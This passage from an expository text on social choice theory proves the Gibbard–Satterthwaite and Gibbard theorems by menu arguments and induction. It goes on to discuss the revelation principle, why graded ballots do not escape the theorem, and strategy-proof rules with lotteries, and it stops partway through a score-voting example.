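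Eichinger reports that Satterthwaite thought the correspondence gave Arrow's conditions a new justification. Someone who wants a strategy-proof rule has to accept independence, even if independence has no appeal of its own. The correspondence may look empty to anyone who already knows both impossibility theorems, because the only strategy-proof rules in this setting are dictatorships, one for each voter, and the only group rankings that meet Arrow's conditions are the rankings of those same voters, so the two lists are easy to match.

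That justification is only as strong as the case for strategy-proofness. Critics of independence object that it forces a method to ignore relevant information, such as how many other alternatives a voter places between *x* and *y*. These critics can accept Satterthwaite's theorem and conclude that strategy-proofness requires giving up too much.

### A proof for two voters

The theorem has a short proof for two voters that uses the set of outcomes one voter can still obtain once the other has voted. Sen calls this an option set, and it is also called a menu. He traces the technique to a 1983 article by Barberà and to Barberà and Peleg (1990), *Strategy-proof voting schemes with continuous preferences*.

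Suppose two voters submit strict rankings. Let voter 2's menu *M*(*P*₁) be the set of outcomes that voter 2 can produce by choosing a ranking when voter 1 submits *P*₁. Under plurality with candidates *a*, *b* and *c* and ties broken alphabetically, the menus are as follows.

| Voter 1 votes for | Voter 2's menu |
|---|---|
| *a* | *a* |
| *b* | *a*, *b* |
| *c* | *a*, *b*, *c* |

For example, if voter 1 votes for *b*, voter 2 can elect *a* by voting for *a*, but a vote for *c* produces a tie between *b* and *c*, which *b* wins.

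Let *v* be any strategy-proof rule for two voters with at least three outcomes in its range. A voter's "favourite" is the outcome in that range that they rank highest.

*The winner is always voter 2's best item on the menu.* Otherwise, voter 2 could elect something better by submitting a different ranking, and the rule would be manipulable. Plurality fails this condition. If voter 1 votes for *b* and voter 2's ranking is *c a b*, an honest vote for *c* elects *b*, even though *a* is on the menu and voter 2 prefers *a* to *b*. By the same reasoning, voter 1 must always get their best item on the menu that voter 2's ballot leaves open.

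*Voter 1's favourite is always on voter 2's menu.* Let *x* be voter 1's favourite among the possible winners. Since *x* is in the range, it wins in some profile. If voter 2 submits the ballot from that profile, *x* is on voter 1's menu. Voter 1 always gets the best item on that menu by voting honestly, so *x* wins when voter 1 is honest. So *x* is also on voter 2's menu. If *x* is voter 2's favourite too, voter 2 will get it, so an alternative that is both voters' favourite always wins.

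*The menu depends only on voter 1's favourite.* Suppose *P*₁ and *Q*₁ both rank *x* first, but some other outcome *z* is on the menu *M*(*P*₁) and not on *M*(*Q*₁). Let voter 2 rank *z* first and *x* second. If voter 1 submits *P*₁, voter 2 gets *z*. If voter 1 submits *Q*₁, *z* is unavailable and *x* wins, since *x* is on both menus. A voter 1 whose honest ranking is *P*₁ prefers *x* to *z* and would therefore gain by submitting *Q*₁. The two menus must therefore be the same, and we can write *M*(*x*) for the menu whenever voter 1's favourite is *x*.

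*Each menu contains either one outcome or the whole range.* We know that *x* is on *M*(*x*). Suppose that *y* is on it too but a third possible winner, *z*, is not. Let voter 1 rank *x* first and *z* second, and let voter 2 rank *z* first and *y* second. Voter 2 cannot get *z*, so *y* wins. But if voter 1 falsely ranks *z* first, both ballots rank *z* first, so *z* wins. Voter 1 prefers *z* to *y*, so voter 1 gains by lying.

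Suppose we change plurality so that voter 1 names a candidate and voter 2 automatically gets the candidate they like best on the corresponding menu in the table. Voter 2 then has no reason to lie, but voter 1 sometimes does. If voter 1's ranking is *b c a* and voter 2's is *c a b*, naming *b* leaves a menu of *a* and *b*, so *a*, voter 1's last choice, wins. Voter 1 does better by naming *c*, which then wins.

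*Either every menu has one outcome, or every menu is the whole range.* Suppose instead that *M*(*x*) contains only *x* while *M*(*y*) is the whole range, and let *z* be a third possible winner. Let voter 1 rank *y* first and *x* second, and let voter 2 rank *z* first. If voter 1 is honest, voter 2 can choose from the whole range, and *z* wins. If voter 1 falsely ranks *x* first, only *x* can win, and voter 1 prefers *x* to *z*.

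If every menu has just one outcome, that outcome is voter 1's favourite in the range, so voter 1 is the dictator. If every menu is the whole range, the outcome is always voter 2's favourite in the range, so voter 2 is the dictator. This completes the proof for two voters.

The proof uses the assumption of three possible outcomes when it compares menus. With only two outcomes, a menu that contains voter 1's favourite must contain either that outcome alone or both outcomes, but which of these it is can depend on voter 1's ballot. Suppose *b* wins if both voters prefer it, and *a* wins otherwise. Voter 2's menu then contains only *a* if voter 1 names *a*, and both outcomes if voter 1 names *b*. The argument against such a mixture needs a *z* that voter 1 likes less than *x* and *y*, so it fails with only two outcomes, and this rule is strategy-proof and has no dictator.

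The proof also relies on the voters' freedom to submit particular rankings. Some steps consider what would happen if two possible winners were ranked first and second, and each of these steps would fail if no voter could hold that ranking. For instance, if three tax levels lie on a line and voters always like a level less the further it is from their ideal, nobody ranks the lowest level first and the highest second.

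But Sen points out that the proof works even if voters can't submit every ranking, as long as, for any two alternatives *a* and *b*, they may submit some ranking with *a* first and *b* second. With three alternatives, this still requires all six strict rankings. With four, 12 of the 24 are enough, and with ten, 90 of the 3,628,800 are. The impossibility therefore holds even under severe limits on what voters may prefer, if those limits leave the top two places free. Sen adds that proofs that go through Arrow's theorem don't show this, because they use the full set of rankings.

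Barberà and Peleg considered a harder case, in which preferences must be continuous. Suppose the alternatives are points on a map and how much a voter likes a point changes smoothly with its location. Points very near her favourite are then almost as good as the favourite itself, so she cannot rank a distant point second. The proof can be adapted by giving her preferences a high peak at one point and a lower peak at another, so that she prefers these two points to everything else on the relevant menus.

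### From two voters to any number

Sen extends the theorem to more voters by treating two of them as one. Assume the ballots are strict and every alternative can win, which Weber's argument allows us to do without losing any cases. Suppose the theorem holds for *n* − 1 voters, where *n* is at least 3, and let *v* be a strategy-proof rule for *n* voters. Define a rule *w* for *n* − 1 voters by counting the first voter's ballot twice:

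*w*(*P*₁, *P*₃, …, *P*ₙ) = *v*(*P*₁, *P*₁, *P*₃, …, *P*ₙ).

Since *v* respects unanimity, so does *w*, and every alternative can still win. Voters 3 to *n* can't gain by lying under *w*, because they can't under *v*. The merged voter can't either. If that voter replaces an honest ballot *P*₁ with a false ballot *Q*₁, the two copies of *P*₁ under *v* can be changed one at a time. Each change is a lie by a single voter under *v*, so neither can produce an outcome that *P*₁ ranks above the previous one. By transitivity, the two changes together can't produce an outcome that *P*₁ ranks above the original. Thus *w* is strategy-proof and has a dictator.

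Suppose first that the dictator of *w* is one of voters 3 to *n*, with favourite *a*. Then *a* wins whenever voters 1 and 2 submit the same ballot. Suppose some other alternative *b* wins when they submit different ballots, *P*₁ and *P*₂. Voter 1 could make *a* win by copying voter 2's ballot, so *P*₁ must rank *b* above *a*, or voter 1 would have a reason to lie. But if both voters honestly hold *P*₁, then *a* wins, and voter 2 could make *b* win by submitting *P*₂, so *P*₁ must also rank *a* above *b*. This is a contradiction, so the dictator of *w* is also a dictator of *v*.

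In the remaining case, the merged voter is the dictator of *w*. With the ballots of voters 3 to *n* fixed, *v* becomes a strategy-proof rule for voters 1 and 2. If both rank the same alternative first, it wins, because otherwise voter 2 could make it win by copying voter 1's ballot. The two-voter theorem then applies, so either voter 1 or voter 2 is the dictator of this two-voter rule.

The other voters' ballots cannot determine which of voters 1 and 2 dictates. Suppose they could, so that voter 1 dictates when voter 3 submits *P*₃, and voter 2 dictates when voter 3 submits *Q*₃ and nobody else changes their ballot. The two ballots differ, so there are alternatives *a* and *b* such that *P*₃ places *a* above *b* and *Q*₃ places *b* above *a*. Let voter 1 rank *b* first and voter 2 rank *a* first. If voter 3's honest ranking is *P*₃, submitting it elects *b*, while submitting *Q*₃ elects *a*,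 which voter 3 prefers. This contradicts strategy-proofness. The same argument applies to each of the other voters, so none of them can change who dictates, and one of voters 1 and 2 is the dictator of *v*.

Sen warns against starting this induction with a single voter, for whom the theorem is trivial. The step from *n* − 1 voters to *n* uses the two-voter theorem when the merged voter is a dictator, so the two-voter case must be proved first, by the menu argument or some other method.

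## How each theorem follows from the other

Each theorem follows from the other in a few steps. Gibbard started from game forms, whereas Sen's induction completes a proof of the ranked theorem that doesn't use them.

### From game forms to rankings

Suppose a ranked rule has at least three possible winners and nobody can manipulate it. The rule is a game form whose strategies are rankings. A false ranking never gets a voter a winner she prefers, so her true ranking is a dominant strategy and the game form is straightforward. By Gibbard's theorem, some voter is a dictator, meaning that for each possible winner *x* she has a ballot that elects *x* whatever the others submit.

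We still have to show that the dictator gets her favourite by voting honestly. A dictator of a game form may not, for example if the rule always elects the candidate she ranks last. Let *x* be her favourite among the possible winners, or one of her favourites if she has several. One of her ballots is certain to elect *x*. If her honest ballot elected something she liked less, she would gain by submitting that other ballot instead, but we have assumed that nobody can manipulate the rule. Her honest ballot therefore elects *x* or another of her favourites.

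Some ranked rules accept only strict rankings, but a straightforward game form must also give a dominant strategy to voters who are indifferent between some alternatives. Such a voter can break her ties however she likes and submit the resulting strict ranking. If the rule is strategy-proof, no other ballot can elect an alternative she ranked above the one this ballot elects, so none can elect one she prefers. Her ballot is therefore a dominant strategy, and the derivation also covers these rules.

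### From rankings to game forms

Now let *g* be a straightforward game form with at least three possible outcomes. Its strategies need not be rankings, so the ranked theorem does not apply to it directly. But we can build a ranked rule out of it. For each participant *k* and each strict ranking *P*, choose a strategy that is dominant for *k* when *P* is her true ranking, and call it σₖ(*P*). Then define

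*v*(*P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *g*(σ₁(*P*₁), …, σₙ(*P*ₙ)).

Under *v*, people submit rankings, we use σₖ to convert each ranking into a dominant strategy for someone who holds it, and *g* determines the outcome. When we discussed manipulation, σₖ stood for the strategy that honestly represents a participant's preferences. Here the strategy only has to be dominant, so we don't need a convention for which strategy counts as honest.

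Suppose, for example, that participant 1 may name *a*, *b* or *c* or else pass, and that participant 2's choice wins if participant 1 passes. Naming one's favourite is a dominant strategy for both, so *v* elects whatever participant 1 ranks first. Participant 1 never passes under a strict ranking, so *v* is defined without that strategy. Since *v* can leave out much of *g*, we must show that a dictator of *v* is also a dictator of *g*. The proof has three steps.

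*The rule v is strategy-proof.* Suppose participant *k* has the true ranking *P* but considers submitting *P*′. The lie replaces σₖ(*P*) with σₖ(*P*′) and leaves everyone else's strategy unchanged. Since σₖ(*P*) is dominant for someone with ranking *P*, the lie cannot produce an outcome she prefers.

*The rule v has the same range as g.* Every outcome of *v* is an outcome of *g*, by definition. For the converse, suppose the strategies *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ produce *x* in *g*, and let *T* be a strict ranking with *x* at the top. Replace *s*₁ with σ₁(*T*). This strategy is dominant for someone with ranking *T*, so by that ranking the new outcome must be at least as good as *x*. Since *T* ranks *x* above everything else, the outcome is still *x*. Now replace *s*₂ with σ₂(*T*), and so on for each participant. The outcome remains *x* throughout, and at the end everyone is using the strategy that corresponds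 to *T*. So *v* elects *x* when everyone submits *T*.

So *v* is a strategy-proof ranked rule with at least three possible winners. By the ranked theorem, it has a dictator, *d*.

*The dictator of v can force any outcome of g.* Let *x* be any outcome in the range, let *T* be a strict ranking with *x* at the top, and let *d* play σ_d(*T*). Suppose the others could respond with strategies, possibly ones that no ranking would lead them to choose, that produce a different outcome, *y*. Let *U* be a strict ranking with *y* at the top, and replace the others' strategies, one at a time, with those that correspond to *U*. The outcome stays *y*, for the same reason that it stayed *x* before. At the end, *d*'s strategy corresponds to *T* and everyone else's to *U*, so *v* elects *y* from these rankings. But *d* is the dictator of *v* and ranks *x* first in *T*, so *v* must elect *x*. This contradiction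 shows that σ_d(*T*) produces *x* whatever the others do. Therefore *d* is a dictator of *g*, which proves Gibbard's theorem.

If the others have a strategy for blocking *d*, the block must show up in *v*, even if nobody has a reason to use that particular strategy. This is because if a strategy can produce *y*, someone who likes *y* best must have a dominant strategy that does at least as well in the same situation.

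The derivation uses dominant strategies only for strict rankings, so Gibbard's theorem holds even if participants who are indifferent between some outcomes have no dominant strategy. By Sen's observation about ranked rules, even fewer rankings are enough, as long as any two possible outcomes can take the top two places in either order.

### The revelation argument

Economists call the step from *g* to *v* a revelation argument because it turns a procedure with arbitrary strategies into one in which people reveal their preferences. It is as if an assistant asked each participant for a ranking and then played a dominant strategy for that ranking on her behalf. A participant has no reason to misreport her ranking, because if she reports it truthfully, the assistant plays a strategy that is dominant for her true preferences.

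An auction illustrates this. Suppose the price rises steadily and each bidder holds down a button until they want to leave. Nobody can see who is still in, and the last bidder still holding on wins and pays the price at which the last rival let go. Each bidder has a dominant strategy, which is to hold on until the price reaches what the object is worth to them. If assistants carry out this strategy for them, the bidders only have to report their valuations. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest valuation, which is the auction Vickrey analysed. This auction has no dictator, which is consistent with Gibbard's theorem because the bidders' possible preferences are restricted to those in which they would rather pay less.

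The argument became a basic tool of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for procedures that lead self-interested people to a desired result. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the prize committee's background paper for that year's economics prize, credits Gibbard with the first version of the revelation principle. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin proved the dominant-strategy version for mechanisms in general in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* (1979). Under this version, if everyone always has a dominant strategy in a mechanism, some "direct" mechanism, which asks people for their preferences, produces the same outcomes and makes truth-telling dominant.

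Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin remark in a note that although Gibbard allowed arbitrary messages, the search for dominant strategies meant "effectively looking for particular direct mechanisms". This fairly describes the choice function *v*, but Gibbard's conclusion concerns the game form *g*. The lecture notes *Mechanism Design* combine the revelation principle with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that only dictatorial choice functions can result from dominant strategies, which is again a conclusion about *v*. Showing that the dictator can also force any outcome of *g*, whatever the others do, still requires replacing the others' strategies one at a time.

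Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, among others, extended the principle to Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each participant's strategy is best on average, given her beliefs about the others' preferences and the strategies they use. The proof is almost the same. Suppose that in equilibrium a participant with preferences *t* sends the message *m*(*t*), and that an assistant now sends *m*(*t*) for anyone who reports *t*. She has no reason to report anything else, since every false report leads to a message she could have sent herself and chose not to. According to the prize committee, Roger Myerson gave the principle its most general form, which also covers mechanisms with several stages and people who take actions that others cannot observe.

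The Bayesian version of the revelation principle does not produce strategy-proof rules. Conitzer and Walsh point out in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that honesty is then best only on average, and a voter may still do better by lying when the others cast particular ballots. The principle yields a strategy-proof rule only if the original procedure gives everyone a dominant strategy. Plurality does not, so an assistant who knew a voter's ranking would still have to guess how the others would vote. Dasgupta and colleagues add that a designer must know what the participants believe about one another to build a Bayesian mechanism.

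Even with dominant strategies, a direct mechanism may differ from the original when people are indifferent between outcomes. If two strategies are dominant for the same strict ranking, each does at least as well as the other in every situation, so they always produce the same outcome and it doesn't matter which one σₖ selects. The selection can matter when the ranking has ties. If participant 1 in the earlier example is indifferent between *a*, *b* and *c*, all her strategies are dominant, including passing, and the choice among them determines whether participant 2 has any say.

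Dasgupta and colleagues give an example in which indifference causes more trouble. Two people have orderings with ties, and under the direct mechanism each can misreport without becoming worse off. If both do, they get an outcome that both like less than some available alternative. The original mechanism had further strategies that made the corresponding moves risky, but the direct mechanism omits them. Dasgupta and colleagues reply that people may well tell the truth when lying gains them nothing, and that the problem cannot arise with strict orderings. The problem does not affect Gibbard's theorem, because the derivation requires only that truth be a dominant strategy under *v*, not the only one.

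### Why the general theorem covers more

Gibbard's theorem is more general than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, even though each follows quickly from the other. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies only to procedures in which voters submit rankings, and it can leave open the most important question about other procedures.

In the exhaustive ballot with three candidates, only six of a voter's many plans correspond to rankings. Allowing only those six gives instant-runoff voting, so by the ranked theorem some voter will sometimes have no dominant strategy among them, but one of the other plans might be dominant. Allowing more strategies can give a voter a dominant one. Under parity voting, for example, neither a black nor a white ball is dominant, but a voter who could also name the winner outright would have a dominant strategy.

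The revelation argument shows that some voter in the exhaustive ballot lacks a dominant plan for some ranking, however many plans the procedure allows. If every voter had a dominant plan for every ranking, we could match plans to rankings and obtain a strategy-proof ranked rule with three possible winners. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this rule would have a dictator, who could also force any result in the exhaustive ballot. But with eleven voters nobody can do that, since the other ten can elect a different candidate by all voting for that candidate in every round.

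The general theorem follows quickly from the ranked theorem because, in a straightforward game form, each participant k has by definition a dominant strategy that depends only on her own preferences. This gives a function σₖ that turns her rankings into strategies. The ranked theorem already proves the hard part, that a strategy-proof ranked rule with at least three possible winners must have a dictator.

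### Gibbard's route through Arrow's theorem

In the *Econometrica* article, Gibbard used Arrow's theorem to find the dictator. Vlek outlines the proof, which starts with the same *g*, σₖ and *v*, then uses *v* to construct a group ranking of all the outcomes in the range.

Fix a strict order *Q* of the outcomes, such as alphabetical order. To compare *x* and *y*, move both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order of the two. If a voter is indifferent between them, put them in the order *Q*. List the other outcomes below them, also in the order *Q*. The group ranks *x* above *y* if *v* elects *x* from these ballots, and *y* above *x* if *v* elects *y*.

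Plurality shows why the construction requires *v* to be strategy-proof. Suppose three voters rank *x y z*, *y z x* and *z x y*.

| Pair moved to the top | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* and *y* | *x y z* | *y x z* | *x y z* | *x* |
| *y* and *z* | *y z x* | *y z x* | *z y x* | *y* |
| *x* and *z* | *x z y* | *z x y* | *z x y* | *z* |

The group would rank *x* above *y*, *y* above *z* and *z* above *x*, which is a cycle, not a ranking. Voter 2 can also manipulate plurality at the original ballots. Each candidate has one first place, so *x* wins if ties go to the candidate who comes first alphabetically. But *x* is voter 2's last choice, and voter 2 could elect *z* by ranking it first.

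To show that a strategy-proof rule never produces a cycle, we need a lemma that *Mechanism Design* includes in its proof of the ranked theorem. If *x* wins, and the voters then change their strict ballots but each still places *x* above everything she placed it above before, then *x* still wins. To prove this, we change the ballots one at a time and suppose that one voter's change makes *y* win instead of *x*. Her old ballot must place *x* above *y*, since otherwise she would gain by switching to the new one when the old one was honest. Her new ballot therefore also places *x* above *y*. But then, if the new ballot were honest, she would gain by submitting the old one, which elects *x*. This contradicts strategy-proofness.

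We can now check that the group ranking meets Arrow's conditions, apart from the one that excludes a dictator.

- **Every pair has a winner.** Suppose some third outcome *w* wins after we move *x* and *y* to the top. If we now put *x* first on every ballot, *w* is still above everything it was above before, so it still wins. But we have already shown that an outcome at the top of every ballot wins, so *x* must win. Hence only *x* or *y* can win the original comparison.
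- **Unanimity.** If everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, then *x* is first on every ballot in the comparison and wins.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The ballots that compare *x* and *y* depend only on how the voters order those two, since *Q* fixes everything else. Gibbard's name for this condition is "pairwise determination".
- **Transitivity.** Move three outcomes, *x*, *y* and *z*, to the top in the same way. One of them wins, for the reason given under the first condition. Say it is *x*. If we move *z* back down among the other outcomes, *x* still wins by the lemma, so the group ranks *x* above *y*. If we move *y* down instead, we find that the group ranks *x* above *z*. Among any three outcomes, then, one beats the other two, so there is no cycle.

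The construction works for every profile, including profiles with ties, and there are at least three outcomes. With two or more participants, Arrow's theorem therefore implies that there is a participant *d* whose strict preferences always become the group's. (With only one participant, Gibbard's theorem is trivial.)

We still have to show that *d* is a dictator of *v*. Suppose *d*'s favourite is *x*, but *v* elects *y* from some profile of strict ballots. If we move *x* and *y* to the top of every ballot, *y* still wins by the lemma, so the group ranks *y* above *x*. But *d* strictly prefers *x* to *y*, so the group must rank *x* above *y*, a contradiction. So *d* is a dictator of *v* when ballots are strict. By the same replacement of strategies as before, *d* can force any outcome of *g*.

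## Why ballots with grades do not escape

Gibbard's theorem covers every kind of ballot, so asking voters for grades instead of rankings does not avoid the conclusion of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If at least three candidates can win a score or STAR election and nobody is a dictator, some voter will sometimes have no dominant strategy.

A strategy-proof rule has to ignore how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another, even if the ballot lets them express it.

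### Two meanings of "ordinal"

People may call a voting method ordinal because each ballot is a ranking of the candidates, or because the winner depends only on how the voters rank the candidates. A method can be ordinal in one sense but not the other.

A plurality ballot names one candidate and contains no ranking. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule*, still class plurality as ordinal, because a voter's ranking determines her ballot unless she votes strategically. Approval voting is cardinal, because even an honest voter's ranking doesn't determine how many candidates she approves.

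An ordinal method can also use ballots with grades. Suppose voters grade the candidates from 0 to 10, but officials use the grades only to rank the candidates for each voter and then run a Borda count on the rankings. As long as voters give different grades to any two candidates they like unequally, the winner depends only on how voters rank the candidates. Conversely, a ranked ballot can carry cardinal information if voters are allowed to omit candidates and they omit the ones they find intolerable.

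To make the second sense precise, let *F* be a rule that takes a utility function from each voter, which lists her utilities for the alternatives, and returns a winner. Then *F* is ordinal if

*F*(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ) = *F*(*u*₁′, …, *u*ₙ′)

whenever each *u*ₖ′ puts the alternatives in the same order as *u*ₖ.

Approval voting fits this definition only once we specify how voters turn their utilities into ballots. The rule is cardinal if they approve every candidate they like more than average, but it becomes plurality, which is ordinal, if they approve only their favourites. The game form is the same in both cases, because the same ballots always elect the same candidate. A game form is therefore neither ordinal nor cardinal until we specify how honest voters fill in their ballots. Gibbard's theorem does not use that information, so a voting method cannot be exempt from the theorem just because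 it is called cardinal.

### Why a strategy-proof rule ignores intensity

Suppose that *F* does not use chance and that no voter is indifferent between any two alternatives. Let *u* and *u*′ be two utility functions that voter *k* might have and that rank the alternatives in the same order, and hold the other voters' reports fixed. Suppose *x* wins if voter *k* reports *u*, and a different alternative *y* wins if she reports *u*′.

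Since *u* and *u*′ rank the alternatives in the same order, they agree on which of *x* and *y* is better. If *x* is better, a voter whose true utility function is *u*′ gains by reporting *u*. If *y* is better, a voter whose true utility function is *u* gains by reporting *u*′. Either way, *F* is not strategy-proof, so a strategy-proof rule must elect the same alternative for both reports. Changing the voters' reports one at a time extends this result to the whole electorate, so a strategy-proof *F* is ordinal. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) gives the one-voter argument in a footnote.

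Dasgupta and Maskin illustrate the problem with two candidates and grades from 1 to 10. A voter who thinks both candidates are quite good would honestly give *x* an 8 and *y* a 7. But she does better to give *x* a 10 and *y* a 1, because this gives *x* the largest possible advantage.

With only two candidates, score voting gives every voter a dominant strategy, which is this exaggerated ballot for those who prefer *x* and the reverse ballot for those who prefer *y*. If everyone votes this way, each ballot gives the voter's preferred candidate nine more points than the other, so score voting becomes a majority vote and the strength of voters' preferences no longer affects the result.

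The argument does not require three possible winners, and it still works if voters can hold only some of the possible rankings, provided they can report both *u* and *u*′. With at least three possible winners and no limits on the rankings, it also implies that *F* has a dictator, because *F* depends only on the voters' rankings and so can be treated as a ranked rule, to which the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

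On its own, this argument deals with only one account of honest voting at a time, such as reporting one's true grades. Gibbard's theorem shows that, for a method with three or more possible winners and no dictator, no way of turning preferences into grades always serves every voter best.

Dasgupta and Maskin think their version of the result supports Arrow's view that we can discover whether someone prefers *x* to *y* by offering a choice between them, but cannot reliably discover how strong the preference is. The argument does support this for elections, but not where outcomes include payments, as in Vickrey's auction. A bidder who values a painting at 60 would rather buy it for 50 than go without, while one who values it at 40 would rather go without. Because the two bidders value the painting differently, they rank the outcomes differently, so the auction can respond to how much they want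 it. Voters choosing among three candidates have no outcomes with payments to compare. Ehlers and colleagues therefore confine their results to settings without payments, such as voting, school places and kidney exchange.

### Voters who are indifferent

The argument assumed that a voter who gets *y* instead of *x* must be better or worse off. If she likes *x* and *y* equally, a strategy-proof rule can use the strength of her other preferences to choose between the two.

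Suppose voter 1 grades *a*, *b* and *c* from 0 to 10, and her highest-graded candidate wins. If *a* and *b* share her top grade, then *a* wins if she gives *c* less than 5, and *b* wins otherwise. The rule breaks any other ties alphabetically. The grades 10, 10, 2 elect *a* and the grades 10, 10, 8 elect *b*, although both express the same order. The rule is strategy-proof because voter 1 always gets one of her favourites and no other voter affects the result.

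In general, if two reports with the same order produce different winners under a strategy-proof rule, the voter must be indifferent between those winners. The intensities she reports can then matter to other people but not to her. This doesn't provide a way to avoid a dictator, since Gibbard's theorem also covers indifferent voters, and the rule in the example has a dictator.

Indifference matters more when a group divides things among its members. Carroll (2018), in *On mechanisms eliciting ordinal preferences*, points out that in matching problems each person is indifferent among allocations that give them the same object. Heo and Manjunath (2025), in *Ordinality in Random Allocation*, write that clearly any strategy-proof rule without lotteries must ignore cardinal information. This is true of what each person receives, but not of the allocation as a whole.

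For example, suppose Ann, Bob and Carol are dividing three rooms. Ann gets her favourite. If her second choice is closer in utility to her first than to her third, Bob chooses next, and otherwise Carol does. Ann can't gain by lying, because she gets her favourite room anyway. Bob and Carol can't gain by lying either, because they can't affect who chooses next. Yet the strength of Ann's preferences can affect which rooms Bob and Carol get.

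Ehlers and colleagues exclude rules like this by requiring non-bossiness: nobody can change what others receive without changing their own outcome. In an election everyone gets the same winner, so the condition holds automatically. Indifference between candidates is therefore the only exception to the result for rules without chance.

### Elections with very many voters

Dasgupta and Maskin prove a version of the result for large elections. To make ties negligible, they represent the electorate as a continuum, with a voter for every point between 0 and 1, so they measure the share of voters with each preference instead of counting voters. With 100 voters, two candidates may well tie under plurality, but in a continuum a tie requires two shares to be exactly equal, which has probability zero.

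In a continuum of voters, no single ballot could change the winner under a rule such as score voting, so every voter would trivially have a dominant strategy. Dasgupta and Maskin therefore require group strategy-proofness, under which no coalition can change the winner in a way that benefits all its members. They also require decisiveness, meaning that the rule produces a single winner without chance in all but a negligible set of profiles. They exclude indifference and assume that the rule sorts utility functions into a finite number of classes and treats those within a class alike, as a ballot with ten grades does.

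Under these assumptions, a rule that is decisive and group strategy-proof must be ordinal, except possibly in a negligible set of profiles. To prove this, suppose two profiles differ in the voters' intensities but not in their rankings. Take all the voters who rank the candidates in one particular order, such as *x y z*, and replace their old utility functions with their new ones. If this changed the winner, these voters would all agree on which of the two winners was better. They would then gain by misreporting together, either by reporting the new utilities when the old ones are true or the reverse. So the winner stays the same. Doing this for each of the other orders, of which there are finitely many, turns the first profile into the second without changing the winner.

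A coalition of everyone with the same ranking could be a third of the electorate, which would be hard to organise. Dasgupta and Maskin note that small coalitions are enough, because one can divide the voters with each ranking into arbitrarily small groups and change the utilities of one group at a time.

Dasgupta and Maskin's published theorem does not require anonymity, the condition that the rule treat all voters alike. Their 2019 draft, *Elections and Strategic Voting*, did include anonymity in the theorem, with a note that a more complicated argument could do without it. The change matters for comparison with Gibbard's theorem because anonymity already rules out a dictator.

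The published article also contains an impossibility theorem for rules with three or more candidates, which combines strategy-proofness with several other conditions. Dasgupta and Maskin write that it follows directly from the work of Gibbard and Satterthwaite, "except that they also impose ordinality". That is true of the theorem about ranked rules, but Gibbard's 1973 theorem about game forms doesn't impose ordinality. A reader who knew only this remark could easily think that the 1973 result still needed extending to grades.

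*Ordinality of a voting system and reduction of coalitional manipulability* (2014) partly answers a separate question, whether grades make successful lies rarer. It shows that if voters' preferences are statistically independent, then for every cardinal method there is an ordinal method that coalitions can manipulate no more often. The result doesn't show that a familiar ordinal method like the Borda count does better than score voting.

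### Rules that choose by lottery

The argument about *x* and *y* no longer works when a rule may choose the winner by lottery, because two voters with the same ranking of the candidates may disagree about which lottery is better. In *Continuity and incentive compatibility in cardinal mechanisms* (*Journal of Mathematical Economics*, 2020), Ehlers and colleagues ask how much cardinal information a strategy-proof rule can use in that case. They assume that voters compare lotteries by expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, and that no voter is indifferent between alternatives.

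Multiplying all of a voter's utilities by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change which lotteries she prefers. Ehlers and colleagues prove that a strategy-proof rule must ignore such changes, except on a set of utility functions of measure zero. If small changes in a voter's intensities never cause a jump in the probabilities, there are no exceptions. The rule may still respond to other differences in intensity, such as whether her second choice is nearly as good as her first or nearly as bad as her last.

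To remove those differences too, they require the rule to be uniformly continuous among utility functions with the same order. This means that for any tolerance, there is a single distance that applies everywhere, such that two reports closer together than this produce lotteries that differ by no more than the tolerance.

One voter might have utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 for *a*, *b* and *c*, and another 1, 0.1 and 0. If we divide all these numbers by a million, both sets of utilities are almost zero and almost identical, so a uniformly continuous rule must give almost the same lottery for both. But the division doesn't change the voters' preferences over lotteries, so the rule must also give almost the same lottery for the original utilities. We can divide by larger and larger numbers, so the two lotteries must be identical, which means the rule ignores intensity.

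This proof relies heavily on uniform continuity, which Carroll calls a strong requirement. If it applied to all utility functions together, instead of separately to each group that ranks the alternatives the same way, the rule would have to produce the same lottery whatever voters reported. Ehlers and colleagues defend using utilities with a meaningful scale by giving examples in which the numbers measure something, such as travel time to a public facility. If all the travel times are close to zero, little is at stake, and it may be reasonable to ask that small errors in reporting them have small effects. It is harder to see what the scale would measure in an election, where voters would notice no difference if everyone's utilities were divided by a million.

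Heo and Manjunath use a weaker condition for the problem of allocating three objects to three people by lottery. They first rescale each person's utilities to add up to 1, which rules out the argument about shrinking them towards zero, and then require only ordinary continuity within each order. They prove that a rule that meets this condition must be ordinal if it is also strategy-proof, non-bossy and efficient, where efficient means that no other allocation would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Whether the result holds for more than three people is an open question. Because the result concerns allocations, it does not settle how much cardinal information a voting rule with lotteries may use.

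### A score ballot with eleven grades

For score voting without chance, we can see directly why no ballot is always best. Suppose three voters grade *a*, *b* and *c* from 0 to 10, with ties going to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. One voter's honest grades are 10, 7 and 0. The table shows the results of three ballots she could cast, given two possible sets of totals from the other voters.

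| Her grades for *a*, *b*, *c* | If the others' totals are 10, 20, 0 | If the others' totals are 0, 10, 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 20, 20, 0: *a* wins | 10, 10, 20: *c* wins |
| 10, 7, 0 | 20, 27, 0: *b* wins | 10, 17, 20: *c* wins |
| 10, 10, 0 | 20, 30, 0: *b* wins | 10, 20, 20: *b* wins |

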